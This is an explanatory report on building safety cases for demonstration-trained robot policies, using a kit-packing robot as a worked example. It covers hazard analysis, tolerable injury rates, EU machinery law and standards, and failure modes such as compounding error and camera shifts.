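# Writing safety cases for robots whose behaviour is learned from human demonstrations

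## Robots trained by demonstration, and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades. People have much less experience writing them for general-purpose robots, which learn what to do mainly from recordings of people doing the work by remote control. Developers collect examples of tasks such as packing a box or tying a bag, and train a neural network on them rather than writing a program for each task. The resulting model, which roboticists call a policy, turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into motion.

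Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use "generalist robot" to mean an AI system that has a body, takes a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, and acts on the world. Their running example is a home robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs. Most of the same problems arise with a simpler robot that packs repair kits at a factory bench, with people working beside it and a knife among the tools.

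### How developers make a policy

Training starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the session. In one common rig, ALOHA, the operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand and two "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Other rigs use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Each recorded performance of a task is called a demonstration and contains video from several cameras, the joint positions, the operator's commands and usually a sentence describing the task.

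Collecting demonstrations has become an industry of its own. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) describes a site of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, Texas, where the company's Apollo 2 humanoids gather data both by teleoperation and by running autonomously. Similar operations run at customers' sites, including those of Mercedes-Benz and the logistics firm GXO. The data goes into training Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's family of robot models.

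Demonstrations are expensive, so developers rarely start with an untrained network. They take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further to output robot actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Pretraining gives the model knowledge that no teleoperator could demonstrate item by item, such as what a rain jacket looks like. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one such model, trained on public text, images and video, plus robot data covering thousands of tasks on three embodiments (particular robot bodies with their hands and sensors): ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The later Gemini Robotics 2 was trained on a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

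The usual way to turn demonstrations into behaviour is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on what the operators did. Let o stand for what the robot sensed at some moment, ℓ for the instruction, and a for the action that the operator then commanded (in practice, often a short run of actions). Over N recorded moments, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ, ℓᵢ; θ)

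where π(a | o, ℓ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on whatever the person did. Some developers minimise the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions instead, and others train the network to recover a recorded action from a noisy copy of it, but the target is the same.

The formula has no term for harm, and it gives every recorded moment the same weight. Suppose a data set holds a million moments, and a colleague's hand is near the gripper in 400 of them. Those 400 carry 0.04% of the weight in the average, so a policy could do rather badly on all of them with little effect on its loss. The loss also covers only situations that the operators got into, but when a policy controls the arm, its own small errors lead it into others.

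Developers then post-train the model with more demonstrations of the particular job on the particular robot, and sometimes with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the smallest model in that family adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. It is less clear whether post-training can make a robot safe. Sinha and colleagues think robotics is following language models, which got much of their safety from post-training, but is far behind them. They leave open how much post-training can improve safety on specific tasks before it erodes the model's general competence.

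SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoids pair a VLA with a reasoning model that draws up a plan and passes it to the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather, selects what to take, and sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks that instruction into movements of a few seconds each. The reasoning model monitors for success and determines when to go on to the next step.

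This division is attractive for safety because people can read the plan. But it also creates an interface between two models, and Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches of timing or representation there can produce unsafe behaviour that neither model would produce alone. For the kit-packing robot, the instruction to put the knife in the tray may be sensible while the path the VLA generates runs past somebody's wrist. A safety case therefore has to cover both models and the interface between them.

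### Where these robots stand in late 2026

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million industrial robots in use, still mostly single-purpose machines that repeat one job, and describes versatile AI-driven robots as still "glitchy". But humanoid shipments are growing, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026.

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, was the first model in its family to control a whole humanoid, including its walking. Its success rate varied widely by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reported the laboratory's own figures, in which the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. It picked objects up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. The Next Web's *Google’s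 new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described the robots as slow, and as clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

Less than four months later, Parada (2026) introduced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describing it as the laboratory's most capable VLA. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than earlier models', depending on the type of task. Only the company's robotics partners can use it.

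The result closest to ordinary factory work came with that release. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together, the two models succeeded 96% of the time.

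The 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid on a working line and good evidence that the job is feasible, but it is much less useful for a safety case. As 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials (a trial is one attempt at a task by the trained policy), their duration or the pace of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 trials out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to nearly 100%; with 960 out of 1,000, it runs from about 95% to 97%. More importantly, a success rate counts finished tasks, so it is almost no evidence about injuries. A robot can put a bracket in the wrong slot without hurting anyone, and it can fill its container correctly after swinging an elbow past someone's face.

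This problem gets worse as a robot makes more movements. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day. Safety depends on which mistakes those are.

### The parts of a safety case

The claim is the statement the case sets out to establish. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test reports, maintenance records, calculations and certificates. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Authors tend to leave it out because a test's relevance seems obvious to the person who ran it. Context fixes what the words of the claim mean. For a robot, the most important context is the operating domain, meaning the tasks, objects, places, people and conditions for which the author claims safety. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or a piece of evidence might be wrong.

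Many authors draw their cases in goal structuring notation, which calls a claim a goal, a step of argument a strategy and an item of evidence a solution. The finished thing is a diagram with a differently shaped box for each. A fragment for the kit-packing robot, as plain lines, might run:

- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably safe to pack repair kits at this bench beside trained workers.
- Context 1: The operating domain document lists the kits, tools and people, and defines "acceptably safe".
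- Strategy 1: Argue over each hazard in the hazard list separately.
- Goal 2: When a worker reaches into the packing area, the arm stops before a blade can touch the hand.
- Solution 1: Report of stopping-distance measurements at full speed.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a blade moving near a hand, and a full case would have a counterpart to Goal 2 for every hazard on the list. Suppose a reviewer finds that the engineer measured the stopping distance with an empty gripper. A knife in the gripper extends the arm's reach, so the arm could stop exactly where the report predicts and still cut someone. The reviewer's finding is a defeater, and the author has to either repeat the measurements with the longest tool in the kit or remove knives from the operating domain.

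Safety cases developed in British heavy industry. Nuclear licensing moved towards them after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and they spread much further after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The older offshore regime had relied on compliance with detailed rules. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of each installation be required to demonstrate its safety to a regulator, and regulations put this into law in 1992. Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed goal structuring notation during the 1990s, and in 2020 the American standard UL 4600 extended safety cases to self-driving vehicles. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft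 was safe from the start, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

### The missing specification

Engineers assure ordinary safety software by checking it against written requirements. One requirement might be that a machine must halt within 300 milliseconds when a person breaks a light beam. A programmer writes code to meet it. A reviewer then traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and asks what any leftover code is for. People can still disagree about whether the requirements were the right ones, but they can refer to a written document when they do.

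A cloned policy comes with no such document. The demonstrations take its place, but they show what the robot should do only at the moments somebody recorded. Indefinitely many policies match the recordings and differ elsewhere. Suppose that in every demonstration the operator laid the knife in the kit with its blade pointing away from the neighbouring worker, and that the knives already lay that way round in their bin. A policy that turns blades away from people and a policy that keeps whatever orientation it finds in the bin both fit these data perfectly. Nobody chose between the two, and quite possibly nobody noticed that the data allowed both. They behave identically until a supplier packs the knives the other way round.

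Recording more demonstrations with the knives reversed can settle this ambiguity, but this approach only works for ambiguities that somebody has thought of. Operators also act on things that the sensors miss. If an operator pauses because a colleague is walking up behind the robot, out of the cameras' view, the recording shows the arm stopping for no visible reason.

Sinha and colleagues observe that developers mostly collect expert demonstrations with successful outcomes, and that recording dangerous situations might endanger people. The recordings therefore contain the fewest examples of what to do once something has gone wrong. The robot's behaviour also depends partly on a pretrained model whose training data the roboticists often cannot inspect.

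Skills also transfer between robot bodies. In the tests for *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the ALOHA arms carried out tasks for which only the Franka arms had training data, and vice versa. Google DeepMind advertises on its *Gemini Robotics 2* page that the model can complete tasks it has never trained on. This ability is why a customer would buy a general-purpose robot, but it also means that a safety case has to account for things the robot may do that nobody demonstrated on it.

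The author can write requirements down after training, and a good safety case will contain some. "The policy never carries a blade within 20 centimetres of a hand" is a clear requirement, but it is hard to show that the policy meets it. No line of code implements the rule, and research into what the internal parts of these networks represent is at an early stage, so a reviewer has nothing to trace. The remaining option is to test the policy in many situations and see what it does.

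Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that a safety case for a generalist robot "must rely heavily on evaluation". But testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, as well as slow and costly, so the case has to rely on what they call offline evaluation. This includes question-and-answer benchmarks, detailed simulation, and hardware trials analysed with statistical methods that make the most of a limited number of attempts. The safety case then depends on whether these tests can be trusted. Sinha and colleagues want methods for combining many imperfect offline tests with a few real ones, measures that separate severe failures from trivial ones, and evaluation that continues after deployment.

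Developers already rely heavily on simulation. While developing *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the team ran more than nine in ten of its test episodes in simulation, and found that simulated and real tests ranked models in much the same order. But a ranking only helps a developer choose the better of two policies, while a safety case needs an estimate of how often the chosen policy will do something dangerous. A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still be badly wrong about that rate. The team still considers real-world evaluation necessary for judging a model's quality.

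The argument for relying on evaluation seems right for the policy but weaker for the robot as a whole. A stop circuit or speed limiter that works the same way whatever the policy commands has written requirements, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods. A robot that packs a few kinds of kit at one bench will also meet far fewer situations than the home robot Sinha and colleagues have in mind, which could meet almost anything, so trials can sample those situations much more thoroughly. How much the safety case must rely on evaluations depends on how much harm the conventional parts can prevent and how narrowly its author defines the claim.

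## Stating what is claimed and how much harm is tolerable

The kit-packing robot is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. It is a fixed two-armed robot at a bench in a repair company's depot, where it packs kits of hand tools, blades and lithium batteries. Two workers stand beside it, refilling its bins and closing the finished kits. The company bought the arms, licensed a VLA and fine-tuned it on 5,000 demonstrations of this job. A reasoning model sends the VLA its instructions. The robot packs 30 kits an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or 60,000 kits a year.

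The top claim of its safety case might read:

> The two-armed robot at the depot's packing bench runs version 1.0 of its software and works beside trained adult workers, packing the four kits listed in the operating domain document. In the twelve months from 1 March 2027, it will cause injuries needing medical treatment at a rate of at most one per 100 robot-years.

The claim in a safety case names the robot, the software version, the task, the place, the people, the period and the tolerable harm. A claim that omits any of these is much harder to defend. Without the software version, it would cover a retrained policy that nobody has tested, and without the people, it would cover a visitor who doesn't know how far the robot's arm swings. Suppliers change their packaging, grippers wear and experienced workers leave, so the period needs an end date that forces somebody to check whether the evidence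 still matches the working conditions.

The remaining detail goes into the operating domain document. For this robot, it lists every item in the four kits by part number, the bins they arrive in, the range of lighting, where the workers may stand and the four instructions that the robot accepts. Workers give these instructions with four buttons, which cover everything the company needs, because a robot that takes free-form requests will sooner or later get odd ones. Sinha and colleagues describe users who mean no harm but test whether a robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request. Without the buttons, somebody at this bench would eventually ask the robot to pass them a knife.

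### Why nobody can argue that "this model is safe"

If the VLA's supplier claimed only that the model is safe, a reviewer would not know what evidence could count against the claim. The same weights can control a slow arm with a soft gripper or a fast one with steel fingers, and a wrong movement that might bruise a wrist with the first might break it with the second. How often the movement goes wrong also depends on the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is a model card, a supplier's summary of a model's uses and limits, for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. After post-training on two kinds of robot that were new to it, the model succeeded 53.3% of the time on one and 75.6% on the other.

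Standards writers had already reached a similar conclusion about robot arms. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as "partly completed machinery", and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete system for a specific application (ISO, 2025). The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers had used for arms meant to work near people. Packaging News' *What's in a name?* quotes the new wording: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." For example, an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

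According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot application includes the end effector (the gripper or tool on the end of the arm), the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. An application with safeguards that protect people is a "robot cell", whether or not it has a fence. For a cloned policy, the nearest equivalent to a task program is the weights together with the instruction, so retraining the policy changes the application even if the hardware stays the same.

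Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, takes this argument furthest. He points out that the same Gemini Robotics 2 weights control an Apollo 2 humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, as well as a fixed two-armed platform. Each hardware configuration exerts different forces and can trap a finger in different places, so he argues that each needs its own qualification and that the safety case "does not move at all" when the weights are moved to another configuration. Reichwein runs a company in this business, and he overstates the point a little. Some evidence can carry over, such as the records of how people collected the demonstrations, but whoever writes the safety case has to argue that it does, and someone has to measure the stopping distances and trapping points again.

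### What the model's supplier rules out

Suppliers don't offer a general claim of safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the model card for a reasoning model of the kind that directs the kit-packing robot's VLA. Its terms forbid safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

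Read literally, the supplier's restriction excludes a robot that packs blades beside people. It probably also excludes most factory robots, since nearly all can damage property. On a narrower reading, users may run the model in a factory but must not rely on it to keep anyone safe. The company should ask the supplier in writing which reading is right, because a reviewer can hardly accept a safety case for a use the supplier forbids.

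The exclusions for the on-device VLA are easier to apply. Google DeepMind evaluated it mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and puts the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside its current scope. The kit-packing robot is within that scope, but a humanoid that walked to the bench would not be. Google DeepMind also red-teamed the policy on particular robots, deliberately searching for conditions in which it behaves dangerously. It tracked collision rates, among other things, but the card gives no figures for them.

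The same card recommends several layers of safety. A reasoning model handles semantic hazards (those that depend on what objects are and mean, not just on where they are), low-level controllers handle collisions and forces, and hardware-specific protective functions sit underneath. The advice to use a reasoning model is hard to reconcile with the terms of *Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The company might well use such a model to spot swollen batteries, and it would probably help, but the safety case can't rely on it without evidence from the bench about how often it misses one. Reichwein reports that Google DeepMind's guidance also makes developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, so the company has to make and defend the safety claim itself.

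### How much harm is tolerable

A robot-year is one robot working for one year, here 2,000 hours. One hundred robot-years come to 6 million kits, so the target allows at most

1 / (100 × 60,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per kit,

or about 1.7 in 10 million. For a single robot, that is roughly a 1% chance of an injury needing treatment in any one year. "Treatment" here means medical treatment beyond first aid, so stitches count and a plaster does not.

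Whether this is low enough is a judgement, but it can be compared with ordinary injury rates. American manufacturers recorded roughly three injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023. With two workers at each bench, 100 robots would have 200 people beside them. At that rate, those workers would have about six recordable injuries and illnesses a year from all causes, and the robots could add one more. That is a noticeable increase, but the robots also take over a job in which people cut themselves, so the net effect might be an improvement. The workers bear the risk, so the company should show them this comparison before it sets the target.

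The company should also keep reducing harm after its robot meets the target. British safety regulators treat a worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. By the same reasoning, if a cheap cover over the blade bin would prevent most cuts, the company should fit one even if its robot already meets the target.

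A single limit also treats a cut finger that needs stitches the same as a lost eye. The example uses one limit to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real safety case should set a much lower limit for permanent injury and death.

### From hazards to requirements

Engineers usually analyse a machine's hazards using the method in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. They set the limits of the machine, list its hazards, estimate the risk from each and decide whether it is tolerable. If it isn't, they reduce the risk and repeat the analysis, because the remedy may create new hazards. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, has a separate clause on assessing contact between moving parts and people in collaborative applications.

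For the kit-packing robot, the operating domain document already sets most of the limits. To list the hazards, the engineer goes through the packing itself and everything people do around the machine, such as refilling the bins, freeing a jammed tray, wiping the cameras and changing the grippers. People often come closest to the arms when something has gone wrong. The list also has to include foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to straighten a kit before the robot has finished.

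To estimate the risk, the engineer combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists useful criteria that the European Commission must weigh when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment. They include whether the harm is reversible, how many people it could affect, how often and for how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. The engineer can observe most of these at the bench, but nobody knows before the trials how often the policy will make the dangerous movement. It is safer to start with a high estimate of that frequency and revise it using the trial results.

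The best way to reduce a risk is to remove the hazard, then to add a safeguard, and last to rely on warnings and training. The company should therefore ask its supplier to send blades in sheaths, and put the battery bin on the side away from the workers, before it considers the policy. Some blades will still arrive bare. For this and any other remaining hazard, the author writes requirements that somebody can test on the finished robot.

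| Hazard | Requirement | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| A blade cuts a worker who reaches in | A moving blade stays at least 20 cm from any hand | Push a dummy hand into the packing area at varied moments and measure the smallest gap |
| A gripper traps fingers against the tray | The force stays below the contact limits in ISO 10218-2 | Place a force sensor where fingers could be and let the gripper press on it |
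| A falling tool hits someone | The robot releases tools only inside the tray | Record where each tool leaves the gripper |
| A battery catches fire | Grip force stays below the battery maker's limit, and no metal touches the terminals | Log the grip force and photograph finished kits |
| A badly packed blade cuts the worker closing the kit | Every blade lies in its slot with the edge down | Inspect finished kits |

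A reviewer can check all five without knowing how the network works internally. The claim "the policy handles blades carefully" would be too vague, because two people could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the robot had passed.

Each requirement also needs a permitted frequency, since no number of trials can show that something never happens. The overall target covers all the hazards together. If the five shared it equally, each could cause one injury in 500 robot-years, or one in 30 million kits. Not every breach injures someone, so the permitted rate of breaches is

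breaches per kit ≤ (injuries allowed per kit) / (chance that a breach injures someone).

Suppose one in 100 breaches of the 20-centimetre rule ends in a cut that needs treatment. The tolerable limit is then one breach in 300,000 kits, which is five years of the robot's work. The one-in-100 figure is also a claim, so the safety case needs evidence for it.

The battery row differs from the others because the harm may come hours after the mistake, when a terminal resting against a spanner starts a fire in a stack of finished kits. Sinha and colleagues note that such long delays are typical of semantic hazards. A tester who only watches for injuries during trials would miss the mistake, so the test has to include inspecting the kits.

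### Looking for hazards in the commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses to prevent and from who controls what, whereas a hazard list starts from things that can hurt people, such as blades and moving arms. The analyst draws every controller, human or machine, with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could come about.

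At the packing bench, one such command is the reasoning model's instruction to put a knife in the tray. It becomes dangerous if a worker's hand is in the tray. This could happen if the reasoning model acted on a two-second-old camera image and the hand arrived after it was taken, even though the camera, the reasoning model and the VLA all worked as designed. A hazard list would probably include the cut hand, but an analyst working from it might not find the stale image. An analyst who does find it can add another testable requirement, perhaps that the reasoning model sends no placement instruction based on an image more than half a second old. Engineers can check compliance in the robot's logs.

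STPA takes longer, and it produces no probabilities, so it can't show that the robot meets a numerical target. It also works badly inside the VLA, which may command new joint positions many times a second, because asking when each command would be dangerous produces nothing useful. It makes sense to use the hazard list for the bench as a whole and STPA for the exchanges between the workers, the two models and the stop circuit.

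Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the hazard. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint on a robot with open-ended tasks, including those that involve peanut allergies or blankets on space heaters. Even at the bench, the robot will encounter objects that the operating domain document doesn't list, such as a swollen battery or a craft knife that a worker left in a bin. The safety case must therefore also require the robot to leave unlisted or damaged objects alone, which testers can check by planting some.

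### Legal duties and their dates

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions records a correction that moved the date from 14 January. The two laws do not overlap, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so a machine placed on the market by 19 January must meet the Directive, and a later one must meet the Regulation. If the depot is in the EU, the Regulation therefore covers a kit-packing robot that first goes into service in March.

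Under the European Union's definitions, machinery is an assembly of parts joined "for a specific application", and partly completed machinery cannot perform a specific application by itself. A company that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The repair company, which turned bare arms and a licensed model into a packing cell, would therefore probably have the manufacturer's duties. A humanoid sold with a general-purpose policy is harder to classify, because it can do many jobs on delivery although its maker had no specific job in mind.

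The Regulation makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories of machinery (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*). Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", whether in a separate safety component or embedded in a machine (IBF Solutions, *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*). Four industry associations complained that the meaning of this wording was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that assessment by an outside body is crucial for such machines. By March 2026, the associations had dropped that part of their request.

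It is not obvious that a policy with fixed weights evolves, but the company can largely avoid the question by giving the policy no safety function. If a conventional circuit performs the protective stop, the robot probably falls outside both categories. A learned hand detector that triggered the stop would be much more likely to fall within them.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Most of the Act will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

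The July amendments also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A system intended only for automation does not perform a safety function, but the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. That could easily include a policy that moves blades. The policy would be high-risk only if the product also required third-party assessment. The kit-packing robot is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, though the company should get legal advice before relying on this.

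Following ISO 10218-2 is not enough on its own to establish legal compliance. When the EU's Official Journal cites a standard under a law, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. BSI's edition links ISO 10218-2 to the old Directive. According to draft minutes from April 2026 by the Commission's expert group on machinery (MEG, 2026), a review of around 670 standards for use under the new Regulation was nearly complete, and the Commission planned to attach restrictions where legal requirements are new, as they are for AI. The author should check the current citation and expect to argue the AI part of the case separately.

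Other countries are adopting or writing standards too. The American version of ISO 10218 adds a third part for users of robot cells, according to ANSI, the national standards body. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including their mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*).

ISO 25785-1, the international standard for humanoids in factories, is unfinished, and ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. A later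 Part 2 will deal with applications. According to ISO's proposal for the project, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. Cutting the power can make a fixed arm safe but can make a humanoid fall on someone. If the repair company replaced its fixed robot with a humanoid, it would have to write its own requirements for falls and defend them without a published standard.

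## How these policies fail physically

The hazard list for the packing bench identifies what could hurt someone. A hazard log also records how each hazard could arise, the available evidence, and what the company has done about it. The log for the kit-packing robot needs to include at least the causes below, any others found by red-teaming, and the possibility that someone poisoned the training data.

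| Failure | What it might look like at the bench |
|---|---|
| Compounding error | The gripper drifts further off course with each movement and closes beside the tool |
| Changed surroundings | A cleaner nudges a camera, and the arm starts reaching several centimetres to one side |
| Misapplied instruction | A worker selects a new kit, and the robot packs the usual one |
| Wrong object | Two bins change places, and the robot lifts a knife instead of a screwdriver |
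| Delay and jumps | The arm carries on towards a spot where a hand has just arrived, or jerks between plans |
| Excessive force | The gripper dents a battery |
| Fall (humanoids only) | The robot topples onto a worker |
| Unsafe success | The kit is complete, but the arm has knocked a blade off the bench |
| Semantic hazard | The robot packs a swollen battery as if it were a sound one |

### Compounding error

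If the policy moves the gripper 5 millimetres too far to the left, the next camera image differs slightly from every image in the demonstrations. The next action is therefore likely to be a little worse, and the image after that differs even more. Within seconds the gripper can reach a position that no operator ever moved it to, where training gave the policy no guidance.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the policy first departs from the operator's behaviour at step t, and let ε be the average error rate per step on the situations the operator visited. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and pays the full cost at every remaining step. Since the chance of a first mistake at a given step can't exceed the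 error rate there,

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ ≤ T²ε.

If mistakes had no after-effects, the extra cost would be at most Tε. Because mistakes compound, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no proof could rule it out.

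Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving familiar states. Over 500 steps, which take 25 seconds at 20 commands a second, the chance that it leaves them at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make half a mistake per task on average. With after-effects, the bound allows up to 250 bad steps. The kit-packing robot takes two minutes to pack a kit, which is 2,400 steps at the same 20 steps per second, and it would leave familiar states in about 91% of kits. Most of these departures would probably be harmless, because real policies often drift back, but an error rate that looks tiny in training can still matter a great deal on the robot.

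Theoretical results are worse for robot arms than for software that chooses from a few options. Joint commands are continuous, so the policy never matches the operator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can compound even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. In some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes errors that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the training data. The demonstrations can fit two different systems, and a policy that copies the expert closely may destabilise the one it is actually in. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning eventually did worse than sending random commands or none.

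The theorem has exceptions, and current practice uses several of them. Many VLAs predict a "chunk" of actions and execute it before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the underlying system is stable. An arm whose low-level controllers track position commands is roughly such a system. The objects on the bench are not stable in this sense, because a battery that the arm nudges off the tray does not return to its place on its own.

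Another remedy is to change the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues analysed adding small random disturbances while the expert acts, so that the data include corrections. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learned policy controls the system, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data set. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T.

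An operator at the bench could let the policy pack kits, take over when it drifts and record the correction. This should help with fumbled grasps, but it helps much less with irreversible mistakes. No expert can undo a cut, for example, and u for such mistakes can be as large as the rest of the task. The company also can't let the arm drift towards people's hands to collect corrections, so it would have to use dummy hands.

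### Changes in camera, lighting and layout

Much of the evidence on how these policies handle changed surroundings comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Its tests hardly differ from its training data, so a policy can score well by repeating familiar movements. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the ten tasks in one suite, the object to pick up starts in the same place in all 50 standard scenes.

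*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes in seven ways, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose and the lighting. Moving the camera cut the success rate of π0, a widely used VLA, from 94.2% to 15.8%. Newer models do better, though the improvement is uneven. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changed scenes.

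| Model | Standard scenes | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2025 test) | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| ABot-M0 (2026 test) | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% |

The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8% across all the changes and 96.2% with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) performed well with reworded instructions but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

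The policy depends heavily on camera position because it learns to turn positions in an image into arm movements. If the camera turns slightly, every object appears somewhere else in the image, and the arm may reach for the wrong place. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper. In the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, after the outside camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The company should fix its cameras rigidly to the robot's frame and check their positions at the start of each shift.

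Two policies with similar success rates can respond very differently to a change in layout. X-VLA and π0.5, the successor to π0, each succeeded about 98% of the time in the standard scenes. When Ide and colleagues moved the target objects by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only placements where another VLA usually succeeded, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

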